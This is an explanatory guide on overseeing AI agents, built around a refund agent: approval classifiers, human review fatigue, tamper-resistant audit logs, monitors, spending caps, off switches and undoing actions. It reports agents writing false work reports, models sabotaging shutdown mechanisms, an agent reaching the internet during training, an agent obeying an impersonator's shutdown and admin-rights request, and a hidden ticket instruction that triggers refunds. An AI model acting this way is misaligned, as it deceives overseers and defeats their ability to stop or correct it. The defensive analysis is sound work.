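The auto mode in this test used models from other companies for both the agent and the classifier, so these aren't the results an Anthropic customer would get. In a fairer comparison, CAPER replaced the classifier inside Claude Code and the models stayed the same. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first benchmark and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

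Most of the improvement came from the report of effects. Without it, CAPER's reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-code tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the report contained a model's predictions instead of observed effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report, about the same as without it. The trial run added roughly half a second when the reviewer allowed a command.

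CAPER can't safely try out a refund with the real payment service, because restoring a container doesn't bring back money that has left the company. But a refund's effects are simple enough that the refund service can work out the amount, the card and the customer's new total without sending anything. Wu and colleagues also didn't test CAPER against attackers who adapt, for example by writing code that does nothing harmful during a trial run.

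CAPER's reviewer is a model, so the results don't show how much a person would gain from seeing the effects. But that information is unlikely to serve people worse than what they get now. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

### Putting a person after the classifier

If a classifier picks out risky actions and a person makes the final decision, the person can easily make a good classifier less effective. In Anthropic's study, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands if either could block one. If the testers could overrule the classifier, and had approved the same commands as before, the two would have stopped only 137. That figure is pessimistic, because a warning from the classifier would probably have made the testers more careful.

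*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this arrangement with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions, while another decided only on the ten that a reviewing model had passed to them.

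The model sent all seven unrequested actions to people for review, but they blocked only 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed everything. The model saved each person eight prompts, but there is no sign that it made them better at refusing. Some participants may have wanted a lounge pass, and nobody was spending real money, so some approvals may not have been mistakes.

A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it two thirds of the time. Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious compromise but only postpones the decision. A company writing rules for its refund agent should choose "never" wherever it already knows it would refuse.

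All the groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. The groups saw far fewer prompts, and each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. The two studies used very different actions, so this doesn't prove that the wording or number of prompts made the difference, but a team can improve both with little effort.

### An illustration with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions that all need approval, and five are dangerous. These numbers are invented for illustration. The classifier stops 89% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's August study, and blocks 0.4% of safe ones, as in its March figures. The hurried person is as attentive as the average tester, while the careful person stops 90% of the dangerous actions she sees. The results are averages, so they include fractions:

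| Who decides | Prompts for a person | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurried person | 10,000 | 0.7 | None |
| The classifier | 0 | 4.5 | 40 |
| The classifier flags, then a hurried person decides | 44 | 0.7 | 40 |
| The classifier flags, then a careful person decides | 44 | 4.0 | 40 |
| A classifier with the error rates from the independent test | 0 | 1.0 | 1,979 |

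The careful person stops slightly fewer dangerous actions than the classifier does alone, because she can only release actions it has flagged. But she also releases about 40 safe actions that the classifier would have blocked. That matters little for a coding agent, which can usually find another way, but a lot for a customer whose proper refund would otherwise fail.

She also has a much easier job than someone who reviews everything, because about one in ten of her prompts is dangerous, compared with one in 2,000. But she never sees the dangerous actions that the classifier misses. To catch those, the team needs a rule that sends certain actions to a person regardless of the classifier's output.

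The last row shows how much the design depends on using a classifier suited to the work. With the error rates from the independent test, the classifier would stop one in five dangerous actions and block nearly 2,000 safe ones.

### Which refunds need a person

A person should decide when the money is hard to recover, when the records don't settle the matter, or when the decision will affect many later refunds. OpenAI follows a similar principle with Codex, where it tries to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions and make higher-risk ones explicit. For the refund agent, the company could divide the decisions like this:

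| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| $40 for a duplicate charge that the records confirm | The refund service |
| $40 as an apology for poor service | Staff at first, and perhaps a reviewing model later |
| A third "duplicate" from one customer in a month | Staff, after the reviewing model flags it |
| $899 for an annual plan | A billing manager |
| A refund to a new card because the old one has expired | A billing manager, after confirming who the customer is |
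| A higher limit for the agent | A named manager, through a system that the agent can't reach |
| A refund to somebody else's card | Nobody, because the service always refuses |

The reviewing model should take over the small apology refunds only if it agrees with experienced staff on several hundred old tickets, including some fraudulent ones. The limit and the running total should still apply, so its mistakes would cost the company only a few small payments.

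In the example, staff would see about 400 requests a month, or roughly 20 each working day. A small team can read that many carefully. If the business grew tenfold, staff would face nearly 200 a day, and approval fatigue would become a serious risk. Before asking staff to work faster, the company should then give the refund service more records to check so that it can settle more requests on its own.

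### What the approver should see

The billing manager should approve the outcome of the whole case, and shouldn't have to approve each tool call. Otherwise each half of a split $899 refund would look acceptable. For a large refund, the screen might show:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What will happen | $899 goes back to the original card |
| What the customer says | The plan renewed without warning |
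| What the records show | The plan renewed on 2 November, and a reminder went out on 3 October |
| Which rule applies | Over the agent's $500 limit; annual plans are refundable for 30 days |
| Earlier refunds | None this year |
| Can the company undo it? | Not after the payment service has sent the money |

Here the records contradict the customer, but the manager might never notice if she saw only a tool call with an amount and an account number. The harness should fill in the records on her screen from the company's database, because the agent's summary could repeat a lie from the ticket. If the screen includes that summary, it should come last and be labelled as the agent's.

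Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users whether an action is reversible and letting them refuse either a single action or a whole approach. The manager therefore needs one button that refuses this refund and another that stops the agent from acting on the case. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve because they are tired. The screen therefore shouldn't offer to approve all similar refunds in future. If nobody answers, the refund should wait.

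*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from approving it. A support worker whose bonus depends on closing tickets quickly is a poor choice of approver. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more likely to approve. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

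The company can also test its own staff, as Anthropic tested its testers. Once or twice a week, it could add a fake request that breaks the refund policy to the queue, with the payment disabled, and count how often staff refuse it. Staff should know about these tests but not when they will happen. If they approve most of the fake requests, the company can't count their approval as a safeguard, and should shorten the queue or have the refund service block such requests automatically.

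## Can the logs show what the agent did, and why?

Some bad refunds will get past the refund service, the reviewing model and the billing manager. The company then has to find out what happened, what caused it and whether other customers got bad refunds too. This requires an audit log, which records actions and decisions and which the agent cannot alter.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most companies running agents couldn't answer such questions with confidence. Existing logs often leave out retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Others record an action without its details. If a log shows that the agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or what came back, nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

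### One bad refund in the log

Suppose the agent proposes a $40 refund, the refund service pays it, and the customer turns out not to have been entitled to it. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November, 14:22:09 |
| Who asked | Customer 2204, signed in, on ticket 7731 |
| Which agent acted | Refund agent, run 90417 |
| Model and settings | Name of the model that answered; instructions version 31; refund rules version 12 |
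| What the agent read | Stored copies of the ticket and the account record |
| Tool call | Propose refund: charge B, $40, reason "duplicate" |
| Permission decision | Allowed by the refund service under rules version 12; no person involved |
| Result | Payment service accepted the refund |
| What changed | $40 went to the original card; the customer's refunds this year rose from $0 to $40 |

The customer had two subscriptions on the same plan, one for herself and one for an assistant. She had forgotten the second and thought its charge was a mistake. A week later, the accounts staff noticed that nobody had paid for the assistant's subscription.

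The team can find the cause from the entry:

1. Both charges belong to the customer who wrote the ticket, so the agent didn't confuse two people.
2. The stored ticket contains only her complaint, so this wasn't a prompt injection.
3. The stored account record lists both charges but no subscription numbers, so the agent had no way to tell that they were for different subscriptions.
4. Version 12 of the refund rules treats any two charges for the same plan and month as duplicates. Version 11 also compared the subscription numbers, but an engineer removed that check on 9 November.

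The rule change caused the bad refund. The team can restore the check, add subscription numbers to the account record, and search the log for every other "duplicate" refund that version 12 allowed. Without the stored account record, the team might have blamed the model and rewritten its instructions, which wouldn't have fixed the problem.

Nian and colleagues state the general point formally. Checking whether an agent followed a rule requires certain log fields. If every relevant entry lacks one of those fields, whether the agent complied is undecidable from the log, however many events it contains.

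The log should also include failed attempts. Suppose a log of only completed payments shows refunds of $500 and $399 to one customer. They might be for two separate charges. But if a fuller log shows that the service had just rejected the agent's proposal to refund $899, the agent probably split the refund to get around the limit.

Each agent needs its own identity, because agents that share a key can't be told apart in the log. Each log entry also needs to name the person who made the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a case in which an attacker misuses a trusted procurement agent, and the actions look legitimate in the log because they are recorded under the agent's name.

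The team can't make up for a poor log by running the agent again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, points out that vendors change their models, so a second run is a new experiment.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also recording the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. If the account record had included the subscription numbers, this reasoning could help the team find out whether the model noticed them. But the model wrote the reasoning itself, so the team should treat it as a lead and check it against the other fields.

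### Why the agent's summary is not a log

Agents often finish a job with a short report of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the agent's plan and the list of tool calls it executed. The agent writes both the plan and the report, so only the list of calls is independent evidence.

Agents' reports on their own work are wrong often enough to matter. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate reports of this kind made up 22.58% of those episodes. The figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work across all sessions.

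*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it had fixed a program's database setup, but its new code discarded every command meant to create the database. The study collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the error, so it would have missed false reports that nobody questioned. Some of the false reports came with real edits and passing tests, which would make them harder to spot. Codex CLI made similar false reports in Dhuri's study.

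The risk grows when one agent supervises others. Anthropic acknowledges that when its Opus 5 model delegates parts of a job to sub-agents, it can pass on their claims without verifying them. A false report from one sub-agent can then appear as fact in the main agent's summary.

The summary is still worth keeping, because a mismatch between it and the log is a warning. If the refund agent tells a customer that her money is on its way but the log shows no payment, the company should find out before she does. The six agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs.

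### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent that can edit its log can destroy evidence of a mistake or an attack, even by accident. The agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries.

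Many products don't meet that standard. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Nian and colleagues rank the protection a log can have in four levels:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| None | Someone can change entries without detection |
| Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing ties down the content of each one |
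| Hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before, so changing an entry breaks the later links |
| Signed | Digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that made them |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from some data. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of entry *i* depends on both its content and the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

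If someone changes the $40 in an old entry to $4, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in the next entry. But someone with full control of the log could recalculate every later fingerprint. The company can prevent this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to a separate system, or by signing entries with a key that the agent and its harness can't read.

This protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them.

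A signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since the program signed it, but the entry may have been false from the start. The refund service should therefore write the payment entries itself, using its own checks and the payment company's reply. It should also refuse to pay if it can't write to the log, because an attacker could otherwise disable the log and then ask for money.

### Actions that leave no entry

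A log contains only what the logging software could record. Some companies send their agents' requests to models through a gateway, a shared program that can record them. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, notes that a gateway does not record tools that run inside the application or calls that bypass the gateway.

Outside tools cause a similar problem, because the harness can record what it sent to a tool and what came back, but not what the tool did in between. A shipping tool might pass a customer's address to three other companies and return only "done". The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use such a tool to send out data unnoticed.

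When an agent uses sub-agents, the log can lose the link between an action and the person who requested it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request, but not who started the task or how the second agent came to use that add-on. The harness can preserve the link by giving each ticket an identifier and attaching it to every later call and handoff. According to the Singapore Consensus, whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

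Researchers have tried to recover missing information from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe one method that slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in ordinary tests. When the researchers removed all the agents' names and identifiers, that fell to between 21% and 25%, though other methods reached at most about 4%. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would show only which agent wrote the text, not whether a payment followed the rules.

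The refund team can run a simpler check, a nightly program that compares the audit log with the payment company's own list of refunds. If a refund appears only on the payment company's list, it was issued outside the logged route, perhaps by a forgotten script or someone with a stolen key.

### Volume, private data and retention

A log that stores everything is expensive to keep and, as the agencies warn, hard to use. At 1,000 refund requests a month, the team can afford to keep full entries. A coding agent that rereads the same files hundreds of times needs a log that stores each version of a file once and then refers to that copy.

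A complete log is also a good target for thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it may combine the full task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens. The refund team keeps the payment key away from the agent, but would undo that protection if the refund service copied the key into the log with each request. The service should remove credentials before it writes an entry.

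*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of a tool call's inputs and outputs instead of the content. A hash can prove that a document is the one the agent read, but only if the company still has the document. In the example above, the team couldn't have learned from a hash of the account record that the subscription numbers were missing. Hashes also don't hide short values well, because someone can calculate the hash of every amount up to $500 and see which one matches.

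A better arrangement for refunds is to keep the short entry and the stored text in separate places:

| | Short entry | Stored tickets and account records |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Billing staff and the team that runs the agent | A few named investigators, whose access the company also logs |
| How long to keep it | As long as the company keeps its payment records | Until the time for disputing the refund has passed, unless an investigation is open |
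| What it contains | Identifiers, versions, amounts and decisions | Personal details, but no credentials |

Deleting the stored text early limits what a thief can get, but it also prevents the team from investigating mistakes discovered after the deletion. The company should decide with its lawyers how long to keep the text, since data protection law may limit how long it can keep personal details.

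### Finding a problem in time

Reading the log afterward can show why the agent issued a bad refund, but it can't stop the next one. Monitors check the same log entries while the agent is working, and raise an alert or pause the agent when something looks wrong. Some monitors use fixed rules. Others learn what normal activity looks like and flag unusual sequences of tool calls or unusual values in those calls.

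Suppose customers share a trick online that gets the agent to issue a $40 refund, and the agent issues one every minute from 6 p.m. If staff first read the log at 9 the next morning, the company will have lost $36,000. The agent normally issues about 20 refunds a day, so the team could set an alert for 20 in an hour. The alert would go off after 20 minutes, when the company had lost $800. If someone then took half an hour to stop the agent, the total loss would be $2,000.

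Other useful alerts for this agent would include a sudden rise in rejected proposals, a payment with no log entry, and a reply that promises money the refund service hasn't paid. These rules are easier to test than a learned baseline. They also still work when an attacker uses a trusted agent's identity and makes each action look normal, a tactic the agencies say can defeat detectors tuned to normal behaviour.

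There is little evidence on how often logs or alerts catch problems in time. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, most of the visible fixes required the user to correct the agent explicitly. Most episodes wasted effort or trust but did no other damage, so users had time to make these corrections. But those users were watching the work, and nobody watches the refund agent overnight. Aegis blocked all 48 hand-picked attacks in its tests and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. However, it holds each call before it runs, so its results don't show how well a monitor would detect harm already under way or how quickly staff would respond.

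The agencies recommend both real-time monitoring and later audits but give no measurements of either. A team can get its own figures in the test shop by planting bad refunds at random times, including at night, and recording how long it takes for an alert to go off and for someone to act.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

If every product recorded these events in its own format, it would be hard to compare logs or follow a job from one product to another. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation. In its terminology, a span is the record of one operation, such as a tool call, and a trace is a set of connected spans.

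OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for agents and tool calls. The versions from April 2026 cover the refund log only in part:

| What the refund log needs | What the conventions offer |
|---|---|
| Who asked | A conversation identifier, which the team must link to the customer |
| Which agent acted | Name, identifier and version |
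| Model and settings | The model requested and the one that answered; no field for the version of the refund rules |
| What the agent read | Identifier of a data source; the text itself is opt-in |
| Tool call | Tool name and call identifier; the arguments are opt-in |
| Permission decision | No field in the tool-call record |
| Result | Type of error, if any; the result itself is opt-in |
| What changed | No separate field |

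A team that uses OpenTelemetry's default settings can see that the agent called the refund tool, but not the amount or which charge it was for. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems where that is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span.

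Some coding products already export data this way. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists Visual Studio Code's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, though Claude Code's support for traces is still in beta.

The conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. The newer version includes a planning operation and tool-server conventions that can carry a trace from the agent to the server. Field names may change again, so a team should note which version its software uses and test its alerts after each update.

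Traces may not be complete or protected enough to serve as an audit log. Companies often keep only a sample of them to save money, which is fine for finding slow requests but could leave out the one bad refund. The conventions define what a record contains, but they don't specify who can change it. The team can use traces to see how the agent is performing and keep the refund service's complete, protected log as evidence.

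### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered by the Act's Annex III. An agent that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan is probably high-risk, while one that refunds subscriptions under a fixed policy probably isn't, so a team should check again if it gives its agent new work.

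*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it operates. The article lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

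Providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, who use the system in their work, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires otherwise. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it.

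These duties were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, now gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

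A system already on the market before these rules start to apply to it generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A company planning a high-risk agent now should build in logging from the start, because it can't recover events that its software never recorded.

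### What to ask about the logs

The best test is to run one refund in a trial account, export its log and give it to a colleague who wasn't involved. She should be able to work out who asked for what, what the agent read, which rule allowed the payment and what changed. The team should also ask the vendor:

- Can customers export the logs, in what format and how soon after an event? Which plans include this, and does the trial account have features that the plan the company will buy lacks?
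- Are the arguments, results and permission decisions in the log by default, or does someone have to turn them on?
- Does the log include rejected, failed and repeated attempts?
- Does each entry identify the person who asked, the agent, the model that answered, and the version of the settings and rules?
- Which actions by outside tools, sub-agents or the vendor's own servers leave no entry?
- Who can change or delete entries, and how would the customer find out?
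- Does the agent stop if the log fails?
- How long does the vendor keep the logs, who on its staff can read them, and does it remove credentials first?
- Can an entry trigger an alert or pause the agent, and how long does that take?

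## Can it be capped, stopped and undone?

An alert lets the team know that the refund agent is misbehaving, but the agent keeps paying until something stops it. A cap stops it automatically at a set amount, and a person or a monitoring program can stop it at any time with an off switch. The team then has to find out which of the earlier payments it can undo.

### Caps and where to enforce them

A cap is a hard limit that software checks before an action goes ahead. The refund agent needs several, and they belong in different places:

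| What the cap limits | Example | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one action | $500 per refund | Refund service |
| Number of actions | One refund every three minutes | Refund service |
| Total paid out | $1,500 a day, of which no more than $500 between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Refund service |
| Steps | 30 tool calls per ticket | Harness |
| Time | Ten minutes per ticket | Harness |
| Spending on the model | $1 per ticket | The program that holds the key to the model |
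| Data | One customer's record per ticket | Account service |

Limits on steps, time and model spending stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, partly because these also disrupt attacks. But such limits do little to restrict what an agent pays out. A refund takes one tool call and perhaps a few cents of model use, so an agent could refund thousands of dollars without coming near the limits.

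The total has to cover every ticket. A harness that starts a new count for each ticket can't enforce a daily limit, and a limit per customer won't help if a hundred customers learn the same trick. The refund service can keep the total because every payment goes through it.

The service also has to add each refund to the total before paying it. Suppose the agent has paid out $460 of its $500 overnight limit, and two tickets each lead to a $40 refund at the same time. If the service checks both refunds against the $460 total, it will pay both and reach $540. It should reserve the money for one refund before checking the next, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

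A budget alert sends someone a message when spending passes a certain figure, but doesn't stop the agent. Billing pages sometimes call an alert a "budget" or even a "limit", and the spending figures they show may be hours old. A team can find out whether it has an alert or a real cap by setting the limit to $1 in a trial account and checking whether the agent's requests start to fail.

Caps can also block refunds to honest customers. If the agent normally issues about 20 refunds a day at $40 each, it pays out about $800, so a daily cap of $500 would stop it on most afternoons. The team should set the cap somewhat above the total for the busiest ordinary day and send any further requests to staff. An attacker might still use up the cap to delay everyone else's refunds, which is another reason to keep a lower limit for each customer.

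### An off switch that failed

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to do. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time since the agent first got through | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | Monitoring raised an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A member of staff acknowledged it |
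| After that | The run should have stopped automatically, but did not |
| About 162 minutes | Staff ended the run by hand |

OpenAI had announced a stricter standard the month before. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company designed its new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm, or they had to pause the run immediately. The September alert came quickly enough, but the stop took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

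OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training this one. A large training run is harder to stop than a refund agent, but most companies have fewer people watching their agents than OpenAI does, and the part that failed should have worked without human intervention.

A team should therefore time its own off switch from the first bad action to the last payment. It should also keep the alarm going until the refund service confirms that payments have stopped. If the alarm goes quiet as soon as someone acknowledges it, that person may assume the automatic stop has worked.

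### How much a slow stop can lose

The most the company can lose in such an incident is:

*L* ≤ min(*C*, *r* × *v* × *t*)

Here *C* is the cap on the total, *r* is the number of refunds per minute, *v* is the value of each refund and *t* is the number of minutes until the last payment. Suppose customers find a trick at 6 p.m. that makes the agent issue two $40 refunds a minute, and the company takes as long to stop it as OpenAI did:

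| Controls | Calculation | Most the company can lose |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2 × $40 × 162 | $12,960 |
| No cap, but someone stops the agent after 30 minutes | 2 × $40 × 30 | $2,400 |
| One refund every three minutes | ⅓ × $40 × 162 | $2,160 |
| A cap of $500 overnight | The cap applies | $500 |

With the $500 cap, the agent would stop after 12 refunds, even if nobody answered the phone. That would be about six minutes into the incident, before OpenAI's alert would have gone off.

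The $40 in the table assumes the trick works only on the cheapest plan. If it worked for any refund up to the agent's $500 limit, the loss without a total cap could reach $162,000. For a reliable figure, the team has to use the highest values of *r* and *v* that the refund service allows, because an average from ordinary days would be too low.

The formula works for money because a hundred small refunds do about a hundred times the damage of one. It doesn't work for private data, since a single tool call could expose every customer's record before anyone could react. To protect data, the company has to rely on the limits on what the agent can read and where it can send that data.

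### Three ways to stop an agent

"Off switch" can mean three different things, and a product may offer only one of them:

| Stop | For the refund agent | When to use it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one task | The harness stops work on one ticket | Something has gone wrong with that ticket | Refunds the agent has already proposed, and work it has passed to other agents |
| Revoke the credentials | The refund service rejects the agent's key | An attacker may be controlling the agent | Payments already accepted, and replies promising refunds that the agent can no longer arrange |
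| Disable the feature | New tickets go to staff | The fault affects many tickets | Tickets already in progress, unless the switch ends those too |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to put these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down completely. While it investigates, the refund team could start by lowering the agent's limit to $50.

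Telling the model to stop is not enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They did this even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules. These tests were artificial. In a benchmark of more realistic situations the rate was about 16%, but even a much lower rate would be too high for an off switch.

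An agent can also obey a stop command from the wrong person. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrator rights. Stop commands should therefore go to the harness and the refund service, which can check who sent them.

When the feature is turned off, its work needs somewhere to go. The subscription company's ticket form should keep working without the agent, with each new ticket going to the staff queue. Whoever is on call should be able to make this change in seconds, because waiting for a new software release would be too slow.

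The company may need this arrangement even if its agent never misbehaves. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July. A support feature that depended on Fable 5 would have needed another model or more staff for almost three weeks.

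### Work that survives a stop

Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already handed to other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who cancels a task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees that the program has exited. But the agent has already placed a job in a queue, and another program carries it out. Scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent obtained with its original token can also survive the shutdown.

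Zhu and Wang point out that two standard protocols, the Model Context Protocol and A2A (which handles communication between agents), treat cancellation as a request. A successful reply means only that the other system received the request or tried to act on it, so the work may still finish.

The frameworks that developers use to build agents have similar faults. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls in six of them with small programs that recorded exactly when each action took effect:

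| What the operator does | What can happen anyway | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the agent until someone approves an action | Another action from the same step runs during the pause | All five frameworks that can pause before an action |
| Cancels a run | A tool call already under way finishes | All six, depending on how the tool runs |
| Sets a time limit | The action takes effect after the limit has passed | Four of the six |
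| Resumes a paused run | An action from before the pause runs again | LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions |

The first fault matters most, because a person may reject an action that has already happened. It occurs when the model requests several actions at once and the framework pauses only the one that needs approval. Khan ran four models on three tasks likely to cause this. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the framework was waiting for a person to decide. The count ranged from 0 of 300 for a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o.

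These models are old, and the two that Khan tested mostly made one important change at a time on an ordinary customer-service benchmark. But the fault is in the framework, so a better model would make it rarer without removing it. When a job clearly needed two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and writing to her also takes two separate actions.

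Khan also tried a support ticket containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. In 121 of 400 runs, the model requested the refund alongside harmless lookups. In all 121, the refund went through during the approval pause, so rejecting it afterwards had no effect.

Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework. It holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, blocks actions from cancelled runs, and detects actions it has already carried out. When the same runs used the gate, no unapproved actions got through, and each change took about a millisecond longer. The gate works only if every action has to pass through it.

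The refund service can do the same job. Just before it contacts the payment company, it should check that the ticket is still active, that the agent's key is still valid and that nobody has disabled the feature. A refund still queued when someone pressed the switch would then fail at this last check. Zhu and Wang tested this principle in a small simulation. An action that was already scheduled still went through when they cancelled the task, and when they withdrew the agent's authority without a check at the destination. It failed when they added that check.

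They also recommend that a shutdown report one of three results: the agent's authority has ended everywhere, something is still live, or the outcome is unknown. A timeout should never count as success.

Sub-agents need the same treatment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every process that an agent has started or delegated, so that an operator can stop all of them. If the operator misses one, credentials that expire automatically limit how long it keeps its access. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent permission for each part of a job and withdraws it when that part ends.

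A stop can also leave a job half done. The company may have paid a refund without telling the customer, or told her about a refund it hasn't paid. The refund service should list the tickets that were open when the agent stopped, with any payments on them, and staff should settle those tickets before anyone restarts the agent. Otherwise the agent may restart a ticket and pay the refund twice.

If a vendor supplies the framework or the whole agent, the team should ask:

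- Which of the three stops does the product have, who can use each one, and how long does it take?
- Does a stop cover queued jobs, scheduled jobs and sub-agents?
- When someone cancels a run, what happens to a tool call that has already started?
- Does an approval request pause everything the agent is doing, or only one action?
- After a restart, can the agent repeat an action that it had completed?

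### Undoing what the agent did

Software can undo an agent's work in three main ways. It can restore a snapshot, a copy saved before the change. It can stage changes, holding them separately until someone accepts them. Or it can take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one, such as charging a customer again after a mistaken refund.

Snapshots work well for an agent that has its own files. Rashidi cites DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's environment in less than ten milliseconds by copying only what has changed. Another system restored the earlier state in all of its developers' tests.

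Undoing an agent's changes is harder when other people use the same files. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a case in which another person edited a document after an agent had. Restoring the snapshot removed the agent's change but also erased the person's work. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Databases have the same problem. If an agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table makes the database look exactly as it did before the agent acted, but also deletes the colleague's row.

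They conclude that a change can be undone exactly only if the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is undoing the change can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

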